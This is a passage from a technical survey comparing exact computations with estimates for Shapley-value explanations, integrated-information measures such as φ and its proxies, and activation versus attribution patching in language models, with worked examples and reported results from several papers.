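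Take the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). In the training data, 40% of cases are (1, 1), 40% are (0, 0), 10% are (1, 0), and 10% are (0, 1). A tree can compute x₁x₂ by testing either x₁ or x₂ first, and its predictions are the same either way.

| Method | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests x₁ first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
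| Path-dependent, tree tests x₂ first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The model and the data are symmetric in the two features, yet the path-dependent form gives one of them three times as much credit as the other. Mayer and Wüthrich describe TreeSHAP as using a conditional value function, and say this is a main reason its results usually differ from those of sampling estimators. The table shows that the path-dependent form doesn't compute true conditional values either. If x₁ is absent and the tree tests it first, the path-dependent form sends half the weight down each branch, although x₁ = 1 has an 80% probability in the data when x₂ = 1.

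Path-dependent values are exact for their own value function, but they are only a proxy for interventional or conditional values. Rerunning the software or giving it more time does not reveal the difference. This affects ordinary users. Mohammadi and colleagues report that XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, has adopted a new TreeSHAP implementation that supports only the path-dependent form.

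### Estimates compared with exact values

Chemists have made some of the most direct comparisons between estimates and exact values. For *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models* (2023), Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath trained models to distinguish 287 compounds that bind to a particular receptor from an equal number of random ones. Each compound had 5,487 yes-or-no features describing its structure. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, KernelSHAP's values had a median correlation of 0.994 with those of interventional TreeSHAP. For a support vector machine (SVM), their correlation with the exact values from a new method, SVERAD, was only 0.12. The chemists concluded that KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values poorly for SVMs.

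The low correlation doesn't establish that, because the two methods use different value functions. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel classifies a compound by its similarity to stored training compounds, and the similarity between two compounds falls exponentially with the number of features that differ between them. When a feature is absent, SVERAD leaves it out of the count, while KernelSHAP fills it in with values from 100 training compounds. SVERAD also sets the value of the empty feature set, u(∅), to 0, although the similarity formula gives 1 when there are no features to compare.

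The convention for u(∅) alone can change the values a great deal. In a small example from Mastropietro and colleagues, two compounds share two features and differ on two, and their similarity is 0.368. SVERAD gives each shared feature 0.25 and each differing feature −0.066. If u(∅) were 1, the shared features would get 0 and the differing ones −0.316. Every value shifts by 0.25, and none of that shift is estimation error. Mastropietro and colleagues checked SVERAD against full enumeration with 15 features, and the results matched to within 10⁻¹⁰. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether KernelSHAP was estimating the same values.

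Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, extended the comparison to ten protein targets, each with 1,305 to 3,858 active compounds and 2,048 features. They trained random forests, neural networks and SVMs with two different kernels, and explained each model with KernelSHAP and with a method specific to that type of model. KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP again agreed closely on the random forests (correlation 0.97). For the other three model types, the two explanations of the same model had little in common.

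Lamens and Bajorath suggest incomplete convergence and random sampling as possible causes. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the SVMs, though, because KernelSHAP's values for the two kinds of SVM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other, even though the models were different. Sampling noise large enough to dominate the values should have lowered this correlation, unless the runs happened to share their errors. A difference in value functions fits the pattern better. The neural networks can't settle the matter, because their model-specific method, DeepSHAP, is itself inexact. Only the random forests provide a clean test of accuracy, and KernelSHAP did well on them.

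Mohammadi and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every method the same value function. They explained the outputs of RBF-kernel SVMs on 80 texts from four collections, using 5,000 word and phrase features and 30 background texts. Their reference values were accurate to roughly the limit of computer arithmetic. With 1,000 samples, KernelSHAP's largest error on a text was typically between 10% and 43% of that text's largest attribution, depending on the collection. The corresponding range for a permutation-sampling estimator was 16% to 84%. KernelSHAP was more accurate on 61 of the 80 texts but slower, taking 3 to 20 seconds per text compared with 0.4 to 1.6 seconds for permutation sampling.

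Errors of this size can easily reorder the top features. A thousand samples is small for so many features, though, and more would have helped both estimators. If the square-root rule already held at a thousand samples, cutting an error from 10% to 1% would take about 100,000. So KernelSHAP's close agreement with TreeSHAP on molecules doesn't show how accurate it is elsewhere. Even when the correlation is close to 1, the error on a single feature can be large.

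### Guaranteed accuracy for products

The reference values in that experiment came from QuadraSHAP, the method Mohammadi and colleagues propose for models built from products. In the simplest case, each present feature multiplies the output by a fixed factor rⱼ, and an absent feature leaves it unchanged. Give every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t, so its factor is on average 1 − t + t·rⱼ. The arrivals are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, and

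φᵢ = (rᵢ − 1) · ∫₀¹ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − t + t·rⱼ) dt

A single integral replaces the sum over 2ᵈ⁻¹ sets. With two features and factors of 2 and 3, the integral for the first feature is ∫₀¹ (1 + 2t) dt = 2. Direct calculation gives the same value, since the first feature adds 1 when it arrives first and 3 when it arrives second, for an average of 2.

The function inside the integral is a polynomial of degree d − 1, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, can compute the integral exactly from the function's values at about d/2 well-chosen points. Fewer points usually suffice, and Mohammadi and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error from the factors alone, before running the calculation. The bound shrinks geometrically as points are added, whereas sampling needs a hundred times as many samples to reduce the error tenfold. An exact answer for a model with 1,000 features takes 500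 points. In their tests on logistic regressions of that size, the bound typically required 43 points to guarantee an error below 10⁻⁶, but it is conservative, and 14 were enough for every input.

The paper's largest example is a Cox model with 396,065 features for brain-tumour patients. It explains the model's predictions for five patients, using 30 others as the background. The exact calculation took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of 10⁻⁶ cut this to 0.36 seconds, and the largest actual discrepancy was 1.75 × 10⁻⁷. The 0.36 seconds includes choosing the number of integration points, but neither time includes the one-off computation of the points' positions and weights. The guarantee covers only the integration error, not rounding or the difference that another choice of 30 background patients would make.

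### Bounds for neural networks

Most neural networks don't factor into products like this. For them, Boetius and colleagues borrow techniques from neural network verification, a field that proves statements about a network's output for every input in a region. The basic step is to carry a range of values through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit replaces negative numbers with 0 and its input lies between −1 and 2, its output lies between 0 and 2.

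The VeriSHAP algorithm starts with all subsets in one group and computes a lower and an upper limit on what feature i can add to any set in the group. It then splits the group into sets that contain some other feature j and sets that don't, computes tighter limits for each half, and keeps splitting whichever groups contribute most to the remaining uncertainty. Multiplying each group's limits by its total Shapley weight and adding up the results gives guaranteed bounds on φᵢ. For x₁ in the OR function, the first group gives bounds of 0 and 1. Splitting on x₂ gives two groups, each with weight 1/2. x₁ adds exactly 0 to the sets that contain x₂ and exactly 1 to those that don't, so both bounds become 1/2. The algorithm saves time when a group's limits coincide early, because it doesn't have to check the sets in that group one by one.

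Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with an optimised program that enumerates every subset, using small networks and 100 background rows. The table gives median times per input. "Within 10%" means the true value differs from the midpoint of the bounds by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or exceeded the 600-second limit.

| Data set | Features | Enumeration | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
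| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

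Exact computation therefore handles 25 features here, up from 20 with enumeration. The bounds of plus or minus 10% for 60 features are less useful. If the features shared the output equally, each would get less than 2% of it, so these bounds would not determine even the signs of most attributions. In a separate test with a limit of 400 seconds, the bounds for one Sonar input narrowed to about 1.1%. On three other data sets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, VeriSHAP failed to produce tight bounds.

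The number of features doesn't reliably predict how hard the computation is. VeriSHAP found exact values for an image classifier in 34 seconds after grouping the pixels into 64 blocks, which have more than 10¹⁹ subsets. This was possible because u was constant across many of those subsets. The calculation also used a single all-zero baseline, which takes much less computation than averaging over 100 rows. The type of unit matters too. On the Mushroom data, exact values took 25 seconds for a network with piecewise-linear units and 670 seconds with smooth tanh units. The networks in the table had at most three hidden layers of 64 units, so these methods are far from bounding Shapley values for a large language model.

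On the networks they can handle, sampling is much faster if an approximate answer is enough. A KernelSHAP run on the Mushroom, credit default or Auto data took one to four seconds, even with the largest sample that fitted in memory, but it was less accurate than VeriSHAP. Boetius and colleagues argue that a single run gives no indication of its error, so they count the time for 100 runs, which was longer than VeriSHAP took on two of the three data sets. This seems to overstate the time KernelSHAP needs, because Mayer and Wüthrich's formula estimates the error from one run.

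The exact values also made it possible to rank the estimators on networks with more than 20 features. LeverageSHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP that samples its sets differently, had smaller errors than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller problems. The accuracy of TreeMSR, a recent estimator, varied widely across data sets, which earlier tests on tree models with many features had not shown.

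## Integrated information and the measures that stand in for it

Integrated information is a single number for a whole system, unlike a Shapley value. It measures how much the system's present state constrains its past and future beyond what its parts would do separately. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory in 2004. The theory starts from properties that he and his colleagues take to be true of every experience, such as unity, and turns them into requirements that a physical system must meet to be conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version.

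### Computing φ by cutting a system

The calculation applies to units that each have a few possible states, usually 0 and 1, and update together in discrete steps. A researcher needs the transition probabilities, meaning the probability of every next state for every state she could set the system to. Given the current state, she then does the following:

1. She finds the effect that the current state selects most strongly. Each possible next state scores p·log₂(p/q), where p is its probability given the current state and q is its average probability over all possible current states. She keeps the highest scorer, and finds the most strongly selected past state in a similar way.
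2. She cuts the system. A cut divides the units into two or more parts and severs each part's inputs, its outputs or both. A unit that loses an input behaves as if the sender were equally likely to be in any of its states.
3. She measures the loss. If the cut lowers the probability of the selected effect from p to p′, the loss is p·log₂(p/p′). The cause side has an analogous formula, and the smaller of the two losses counts.
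4. She repeats this for every cut and picks the one with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could sever. The full loss at that cut is φ.

In a system of two units, each unit copies the other's last state correctly with probability 0.75, and both are now 1. The next state is (1, 1) with probability 0.75² = 0.5625, compared with an average of 0.25 over all starting states. Cutting one connection replaces one factor of 0.75 with 0.5, which lowers the probability to 0.375, for a loss of 0.5625 × log₂(1.5) = 0.33. Cutting both lowers it to 0.25, for a loss of 0.66. Both cuts lose 0.33 per connection. Under the theory, such ties go to the cut with the larger total loss, so φ is 0.66 "ibits", where an ibit is a bit weighted by a probability.

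If each unit copies itself instead, the two units are not connected and φ is 0. Starting from (1, 1), however, the two systems have identical probability distributions over next states. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, proves that such pairs exist for every system size from two units upwards. A system's behaviour in one state is not enough to determine φ, because φ also depends on what the system would do in other states.

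Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive φ. According to the theory, a set is conscious only if its φ is higher than that of every set overlapping it. Such a set is a *complex*. One of Tanabe's three-unit networks consists of the reciprocal pair above and a third unit that copies itself. The whole network has φ = 0, but the pair has φ = 0.66 and is a complex.

φ determines which units form a complex, while Φ measures how much consciousness the complex has. To compute Φ, a researcher goes through every subset of the complex's units and looks for subsets with their own irreducible cause and effect inside it. Each one is a *distinction*. Distinctions whose causes or effects overlap in a compatible way form *relations*. Distinctions and relations have φ values of their own, calculated by similar cutting procedures, and Φ is their sum.

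### A target that has moved

The 2022 preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* held all units outside the candidate system fixed in their current states. For causes, the version published in 2023 instead averages over the states that the outside units probably had one step earlier. In the three-unit network that both versions use as an example, the φ of one unit alone fell from 0.06 to 0.04, while the values for the complex and the whole network stayed at 0.17 and 0.13.

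A later revision has a larger effect. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi argue in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) that a system makes no difference to itself unless it leaves itself alternatives. They measure these alternatives by −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the selected state, and cap φ at this amount. In a fully deterministic system the selected state is certain, so φ = 0. The table applies both definitions to the reciprocal pair.

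| Probability of copying correctly | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ, 2023 definition | 0 | 0.66 | 1.37 | 2 |
| φ, 2025 definition | 0 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0 |

Perfect copying gives the highest φ under the older definition and the lowest under the newer one. Mayner and colleagues give conceptual reasons for the change, and no measurement prompted it. Validating a substitute for φ therefore requires stating which definition is meant, since a measure that closely tracks the older φ would fail on the newer one.

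### Why nobody computes Φ for a brain

Tanabe counts 3 distinct cuts for two units, 22 for three, 150 for four and 510,313 for eight. By then, each further unit multiplies the number by about eight, and at that rate 20 units would allow more than 10¹⁶ cuts. Finding a complex means repeating the search for every subset of the units, and 20 units have about a million subsets. The theory also requires a search over *grains*, which are choices of unit and time step. The units could be neurons or groups of neurons, and the time step could be a millisecond or a second. The correct grain is the one that gives the highest φ.

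Special structure can remove the need for a search, as it does for Shapley values. Tanabe derives an exact formula for one-way rings of n units, all in the same state, in which each unit copies its neighbour with reliability r:

φ = min{2rⁿ log₂(2r), −n log₂ r}

Under the 2025 definition, φ for a ring of ten units peaks at about 0.94 ibits when r is about 0.94, and no ring of any size reaches 1 ibit. The formula covers only this family, but it gives exact values for systems far too large to search.

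Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ has no definite value for a system with memory, which for brains is a more fundamental problem than the amount of computation required. Consider a unit that fires if and only if it fired in both of the previous two steps. Suppose a researcher sets it to fire now. The probability that it fires next is 1 if it was also firing a step ago and 0 if it wasn't. Treating both histories as equally likely gives 1/2. If the unit has instead been running undisturbed, its firing now implies that it fired a step ago, which gives 1. The formula for φ requires a single probability, and the theory doesn't determine which one to use.

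Counting the previous step as part of the present state would remove the memory from this example. Barrett and colleagues argue that this doesn't rescue the theory, because the search for the best grain has to include every grain, and a single grain with memory leaves the maximum undefined. They also consider treating all past histories as equally likely, but for some systems, such as a random walk, the result doesn't converge as the history gets longer. Kleiner and Tull have proposed using entire future trajectories. Barrett and colleagues reply that the calculation would still require a probability distribution for the parts whose present state it treats as unknown.

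The theory's proponents have a procedure for handling large-scale units, which Mayner and colleagues summarise from earlier work. It starts from the smallest units and assumes that they have no memory. It then computes the probabilities of whole sequences of small-scale states, averages over the surroundings, and compresses the results into transition probabilities for the large-scale units. If the smallest units are memoryless, this appears to give a number at coarser grains where Barrett and colleagues find none. Barrett and colleagues cite the same work but still hold that the number isn't unique. The procedure doesn't help with a brain recording, because nobody knows the transition probabilities of the brain's smallest units.

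Continuous quantities such as voltages raise a further difficulty, because the formulas treat all states as equally likely and no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded range. For these reasons, Barrett and colleagues classify every measure taken from brain data so far as a proxy for Φ.

### Six measures for recorded activity

*Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compares six measures that researchers can estimate from recordings. Most of them use *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. In the table, "past" and "present" refer to two moments a fixed interval apart.

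| Measure | What it computes |
| --- | --- |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Mutual information between the whole system's past and present, minus the same quantity for each part |
| Stochastic interaction | How much more uncertain the past is when someone infers each part's past from that part's present alone |
| Integrated synergy | Information about the whole system's future that the parts provide only in combination |
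| Decoder-based Φ* | Information lost when someone decodes the past with a model that ignores links between parts |
| Geometric Φ | Distance from the system's statistics to those of the most similar system with no influence across the cut |
| Causal density | Average information that one part's present adds about another's future, given everything else |

Whole-minus-sum Φ and stochastic interaction come from two forms of a formula in an earlier version of integrated information theory. The two forms are equivalent when all past states are equally likely. Recorded activity doesn't meet that condition, so the two measures give different values. Mediano and colleagues regard them as equally valid successors to the original.

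Every measure in the table uses the statistics of ongoing activity, whereas φ uses the results of interventions. The difference matters most for systems that are doing nothing. Barrett and colleagues discuss a grid of inactive logic gates, whose Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger. All six measures are 0 for such a grid, because a constant signal carries no information. (Under the 2025 definition, a perfectly deterministic grid would also have φ = 0, although a slightly noisy one need not.)

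Even in an active system, a measure of this kind can move in the opposite direction to φ. For the reciprocal pair of copying units, whole-minus-sum Φ is 0.38 bits at a reliability of 0.75, 1.06 bits at 0.9 and 2 bits at 1. The 2023 φ also rises with reliability, but the 2025 φ falls to 0 as reliability goes from 0.9 to 1, while whole-minus-sum Φ nearly doubles.

### Two nodes and shared noise

The simplest network that Mediano and colleagues studied has two nodes that take continuous values. Each node's next value is 0.4 times its own current value plus 0.4 times the other's, plus random noise with variance 1. The noise in the two nodes can be correlated, for example if part of it comes from a common source. The figures below follow from their formulas and are rounded. They are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

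| Noise correlation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past–present information, whole system | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Past–present information, sum of the two nodes | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| **Whole-minus-sum Φ** | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Mutual information between the nodes at one moment | 0.13 | 0.48 | 1.31 |
| **Stochastic interaction** | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| **Integrated synergy** | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
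| **Causal density** | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Both nodes receive 0.4 times the sum of the two current values, so only the sum carries over from one step to the next. Successive sums have a correlation of 0.8 whatever the noise correlation is, so the mutual information between successive states of the whole system is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats.

As the noise in the two nodes becomes more correlated, each node's value better predicts the sum, and therefore its own next value. The correlation between a node's successive values rises from 0.59 to 0.79. By then the two nodes carry largely the same information, so adding their contributions counts it twice. Whole-minus-sum Φ turns negative once the noise correlation passes about 0.15.

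Stochastic interaction rises over the same range, and a short calculation gives the exact gap. Write H for uncertainty and I for the mutual information between something's past and its present. The uncertainty about a part's past that remains after observing its present is H(part) − I(part), and the same holds for the whole. Stochastic interaction is the parts' total remaining uncertainty minus the whole's:

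Σ[H(part) − I(part)] − [H(whole) − I(whole)]
= [I(whole) − Σ I(part)] + [Σ H(part) − H(whole)]

The bracket containing I is whole-minus-sum Φ. The bracket containing H is the mutual information between the parts at a single moment. For any one cut of a system whose statistics don't change over time, the two measures therefore differ by exactly this mutual information. With a noise correlation of 0.9, the difference is 1.31 nats, more than twice the information that the system's past carries about its present.

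Nodes can be correlated at a single moment without interacting. If both connection strengths are 0, so that the nodes have no influence on each other or on their own futures, a noise correlation of 0.9 still gives a stochastic interaction of 0.83 nats. Connecting the nodes raises it only to 0.86, so in this range the measure mostly reflects the common source of noise. Whole-minus-sum Φ has the opposite fault. It subtracts redundancy, so it can be negative even when the nodes influence each other. Mediano and colleagues suggest reading it as net synergy, in which case a positive value shows that the whole predicts better than its parts, and a negative value doesn't rule out integration.

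Of the remaining measures, geometric Φ stays the same as the noise correlation increases, while decoder-based Φ* falls towards 0, as integrated synergy and causal density do. An experimenter who increased the noise correlation could report that integration rose, fell or stayed the same, depending on the measure. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because the values in the table have no estimation error.

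### Larger networks

Mediano and colleagues also applied the measures to six eight-node networks, all scaled to the same overall coupling strength and with uncorrelated noise. Earlier researchers had optimised two of these networks for high whole-minus-sum Φ, one with connections of equal strength and one with connections of varying strength. Another is a small-world network, a two-way ring with two long-range connections added.

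| Measures | Ranking, highest first |
| --- | --- |
| Geometric Φ, integrated synergy | One-way ring, optimised (varying), two-way ring, small-world, optimised (equal), fully connected |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ, decoder-based Φ* | One-way ring, optimised (varying), optimised (equal), small-world, two-way ring, fully connected |
| Stochastic interaction, causal density | Optimised (varying), one-way ring, optimised (equal), two-way ring, small-world, fully connected |

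The measures agree much better here than they did for two nodes. All six rank the fully connected network last and the same two networks in the top two places. But some of this agreement may have little to do with integration. The mutual information between the system's past and present, which involves no cut, gives the same ranking as geometric Φ and integrated synergy. The order also depends on the scaling. When the overall coupling is weaker, the two optimised networks overtake the one-way ring and have the highest whole-minus-sum Φ, as their designers intended.

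For a broader test, they generated random networks with different numbers of connections and levels of noise correlation, and averaged each measure over 50 networks per setting. As the noise correlation increased, whole-minus-sum Φ, integrated synergy and causal density fell, while stochastic interaction, decoder-based Φ* and geometric Φ rose. The rise in Φ* reverses the result from the two-node network. A small example can prove that two measures differ, but it doesn't reliably show which way either will move in a larger system.

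Mediano and colleagues recommend developing integrated synergy, Φ* and causal density further. They think a good measure should be highest when a system combines integration with independence among its parts, and these three peaked at intermediate levels of correlation in the random networks. This tests the measures against an intuition about complexity rather than against φ, and Mediano and colleagues caution against treating them as approximations to the theory's own quantity. Integrated synergy also depends on a definition of redundancy, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

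### Searching fewer cuts

Most of these measures require a search for the system's weakest cut, so they retain some of φ's computational burden. Eight nodes can be divided into groups in 4,140 ways, and 20 nodes in about 5 × 10¹³ ways. Allowing only two groups reduces these numbers to 127 and 524,287. Mediano and colleagues considered only cuts into equal halves, of which there are 35 for eight nodes and 92,378 for 20. The number of such cuts grows exponentially, not as n² as they state.

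Considering only cuts into equal halves also avoids the need to correct for the size of the parts. A very small part can't share much information with the rest, so a search over unequal cuts tends to select cuts that separate a single node. Dividing by a correction factor counteracts this tendency but can make the results unstable, so that small changes in the system cause large jumps. However, restricting the search to equal halves risks missing a system's natural division when that division is uneven.

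Mediano and colleagues describe several faster methods. Toker and Sommer use clustering to propose a few plausible cuts and take the weakest of those, which is practical for networks of hundreds of nodes. Hidaka and Oizumi use the submodularity of mutual information, a form of diminishing returns, to find the weakest two-way cut efficiently. Their method is guaranteed to find it only when the measure is the mutual information between parts at a single moment, with no correction for size. Arsiwalla and Verschure skip the search and separate every node from every other. For stochastic interaction, this cut gives the largest possible value, so the result is an upper bound.

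These methods find a measure's weakest cut more accurately, but they do not change the gap between that measure and φ. A perfect search for the cut that minimises stochastic interaction would still return about 0.83 nats for two unconnected nodes with strongly correlated noise.

### Tests against exact values

*Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) compares substitutes for integrated information with the exact quantity on systems small enough for the exact value to be computed. It uses Φ from version 3.0 of the theory, which has a different formula. The computation required grows as n·53ⁿ for n two-state units, so the practical limit is about 10 to 12 units.

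Nilsen and colleagues generated 2,032 random networks of three to six units. Every connection had a weight of 1 or −1, and a unit switched on if its weighted inputs summed to at least 1. For each network, they computed the exact Φ in every reachable state, 61,224 states in all. They then generated activity by starting the network in each possible state and letting it run, and applied the measures designed for recordings to this activity. Those measures give one number per network, so they compared them with each network's peak Φ, its highest value in any state.

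The two shortcuts in the PyPhi software were very accurate. Checking only the cuts that isolate a single unit gave values that correlated above 0.99 with the exact Φ and overestimated it by 2% to 4%, as an upper bound should. Ignoring new causal structure is only a proxy, but it matched the exact values almost perfectly on the systems tested. Both shortcuts reduced computation only slightly, because they still need the full transition probabilities and the computation they require still grows exponentially.

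Cheaper measures did less well. The table gives rank correlations with peak Φ, where 1 would mean that the two orderings are identical.

| Measure | Rank correlation with peak Φ |
| --- | --- |
| Φ from version 2.0 of the theory | 0.84 |
| Number of states that the network can reach | 0.83 |
| Decoder-based Φ* | 0.82 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity (how poorly the activity compresses) | 0.72 |
| Variability of the units' activity | 0.72 |
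| Entropy of the observed states | between 0.71 and 0.72 |
| Stochastic interaction | below 0.54 |
| Mutual information between parts | below 0.54 |

Even the higher correlations are partly due to two groups of networks that are easy to distinguish. Many of the networks had a peak Φ of exactly 0, because they could be cut without loss, or exactly 1, which usually meant that the core of the network was a simple one-way loop. Without these two groups, the correlation fell to 0.70 for the number of reachable states and for Φ*, and to 0.62 for Lempel–Ziv complexity. For most of the measures, a low score reliably meant a low Φ, but networks with high scores varied widely in Φ. Φ* also gave high values to a cluster of networks whose Φ was low. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that the type of cut could be part of the reason. Version 3.0 can cut connections in one direction only, which gives a purely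 feedforward network a Φ of 0. Measures such as Φ* separate the parts completely, so they find some integration in the same network.

The measures based on recorded activity could not track Φ from one state to the next because none produces a value for a single state. The measure from version 2.0 of the theory does, but its correlation with Φ dropped from 0.84 to 0.62 when Nilsen and colleagues compared individual states instead of peaks. They conclude that the better measures could help compare groups of networks but are unreliable for any one network.

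The 2025 revision weakens this test as evidence about the current φ. All 2,032 networks are deterministic, so each would now have φ = 0 in every state if its individual units are taken as the grain, and no measure can correlate with a constant. A new comparison would need noisy networks.

Machine learning can also be used to extend estimates from small systems to large ones. Hosaka (2025), in *Graph neural networks for integrated information and major complex estimation*, trained a neural network on exact version 3.0 values for random systems of five to seven units, and then used a network of this kind to estimate Φ for larger systems. One was a rough model of a split brain, with 100 units in two halves. With few connections between the halves, the estimates placed the complex in one half. As connections were added, the complex spread across most of the system and the estimated Φ gradually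 rose. The theory would lead one to expect this pattern, but no exact value for 100 units is available for comparison. Hosaka describes accurate estimation as difficult and claims only that the estimates preserve qualitative patterns seen in small systems.

### Measures on living tissue

Researchers now apply such proxies to living neurons. Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, stimulated cultures of neurons through 32 electrodes over 100 sessions, in patterns generated by two hidden sources. The cultures gradually came to respond differently to each source. The team calculated an integrated-information measure for every pair of responsive recording electrodes and treated the results as link strengths in a network. Fast algorithms can find the weakest cut of such a network, which made the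 search feasible with hundreds of electrodes.

Integration by this measure rose in the early sessions and later declined or levelled off. Mayama and colleagues limit their claims to the behaviour of proxies, and using pairs of neurons restricts what the measure can detect. Suppose a neuron fires exactly when one, but not both, of two others has just fired, and those two each fire half the time, independently of each other. Neither alone gives any information about the third, so a pairwise measure detects no link to it, although together they completely determine its activity.

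The *perturbational complexity index* (PCI) is the most successful measure to come out of the theory, though it doesn't try to estimate Φ. Researchers stimulate a person's cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the response with scalp electrodes, and calculate how diverse the response is across electrodes and over time. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. Barrett and colleagues report that PCI is reliably lower in those states than in wakefulness, and that doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries.

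Researchers therefore validate PCI against states of consciousness, which they can establish independently in healthy people by waking them or asking them. This is the validation clinicians need, and it is useful whether or not integrated information theory is true. The results also support the theory's general idea, since consciousness does seem to accompany brain responses that are both widespread and varied. But Barrett and colleagues point out that weaker versions of the theory predict the same results without equating consciousness with Φ. Global neuronal workspace theory, a rival account, arguably predicts them too.

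Evidence for the specific claim about Φ would require a link between PCI and Φ. Barrett and colleagues cite Nilsen and colleagues' small networks as a proof of principle for such a link, but Nilsen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include PCI. The closest measure it includes is Lempel–Ziv complexity, which correlates with Φ at 0.72. If Φ is undefined for systems with memory, no realistic whole-brain model can supply the link either.

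Even if someone found a moderate correlation between PCI and Φ, it would not show that Φ tracks level of consciousness. If PCI had a correlation of 0.7 with both, the correlation between Φ and level of consciousness could be as low as 0.7 × 0.7 − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02, so the two might be uncorrelated.

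## The effect of one model component and its gradient estimate

Activation patching measures the effect of a single model component exactly, but it requires a separate run of the model for each component. The language model Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, but the estimates can be badly wrong.

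Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the exact effect. Let x be a prompt, x′ a contrasting prompt, and n(x′) the activation of component n when the model M runs on x′. Let L be some number read off the output, such as the log-probability of the correct next token. Then

I(n) = L(M(x | do(n ← n(x′)))) − L(M(x))

The standard notation do(n ← n(x′)) means that the researcher overwrites n with its value from the other prompt. To study a behaviour rather than just one prompt, she averages I(n) over many pairs of prompts.

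### Exact effects that differ

The formula has one correct answer for each choice of replacement value, prompt and output number L, so activation patching defines a family of targets.

An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. Suppose a head's output is a single number, which the model adds to the score for the right answer. The head outputs 6 on the current prompt, 4 on the contrasting prompt and 5 on average. Replacing its output with zero lowers the score by 6, replacing it with the average lowers the score by 1, and replacing it with the value from the contrasting prompt (*resampling*) lowers the score by 2. A head that outputs 5 on every prompt would have an effect of 5 under zero replacement and 0 under the other two.

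*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation from it. Zero replacement removes both, and mean replacement removes only the deviation. Zero has no special status inside the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, so there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Another option is to replace the output with the constant that minimises the model's loss. *Thinking Sparks!* still used zero in its experiments, because the practical versions of mean replacement often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary tests.

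How a prompt is corrupted also affects which components seem important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested this on *indirect object identification* (IOI), a standard task with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with the other name or by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. They then restored the original activation of one attention head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

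Earlier researchers identified by hand which heads in GPT-2 small perform this task. The table shows how many of these heads each combination detected. The *logit difference* is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, before it converts scores to probabilities.

| Heads (number known) | Swap, probability | Noise, probability | Swap, logit difference | Noise, logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
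| Copy a name to the output (3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Detect the repeated name (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suppress the repeated name (4) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Work against the right answer (2) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Continue repeated patterns (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No combination found more than 8 of the 13. Noise also produced a negative effect estimate for a head that helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda traced this to the head's attention pattern, which largely disappeared under noise, and they suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur on ordinary text. In a test of factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, the peak in measured importance around layer 16 was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They recommend swapping, though they don't claim that results from noise are illusory.

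Measuring effects in probability can hide components that hurt performance. Suppose a corrupted prompt leaves the right answer with a probability of 0.02. A component that raises the answer's logit by 4 lifts that probability to 0.53, while one that lowers the logit by 4 reduces it by just under 0.02. The two effects are the same size in logits, but the first is about 26 times as large in probability. This is part of why Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference.

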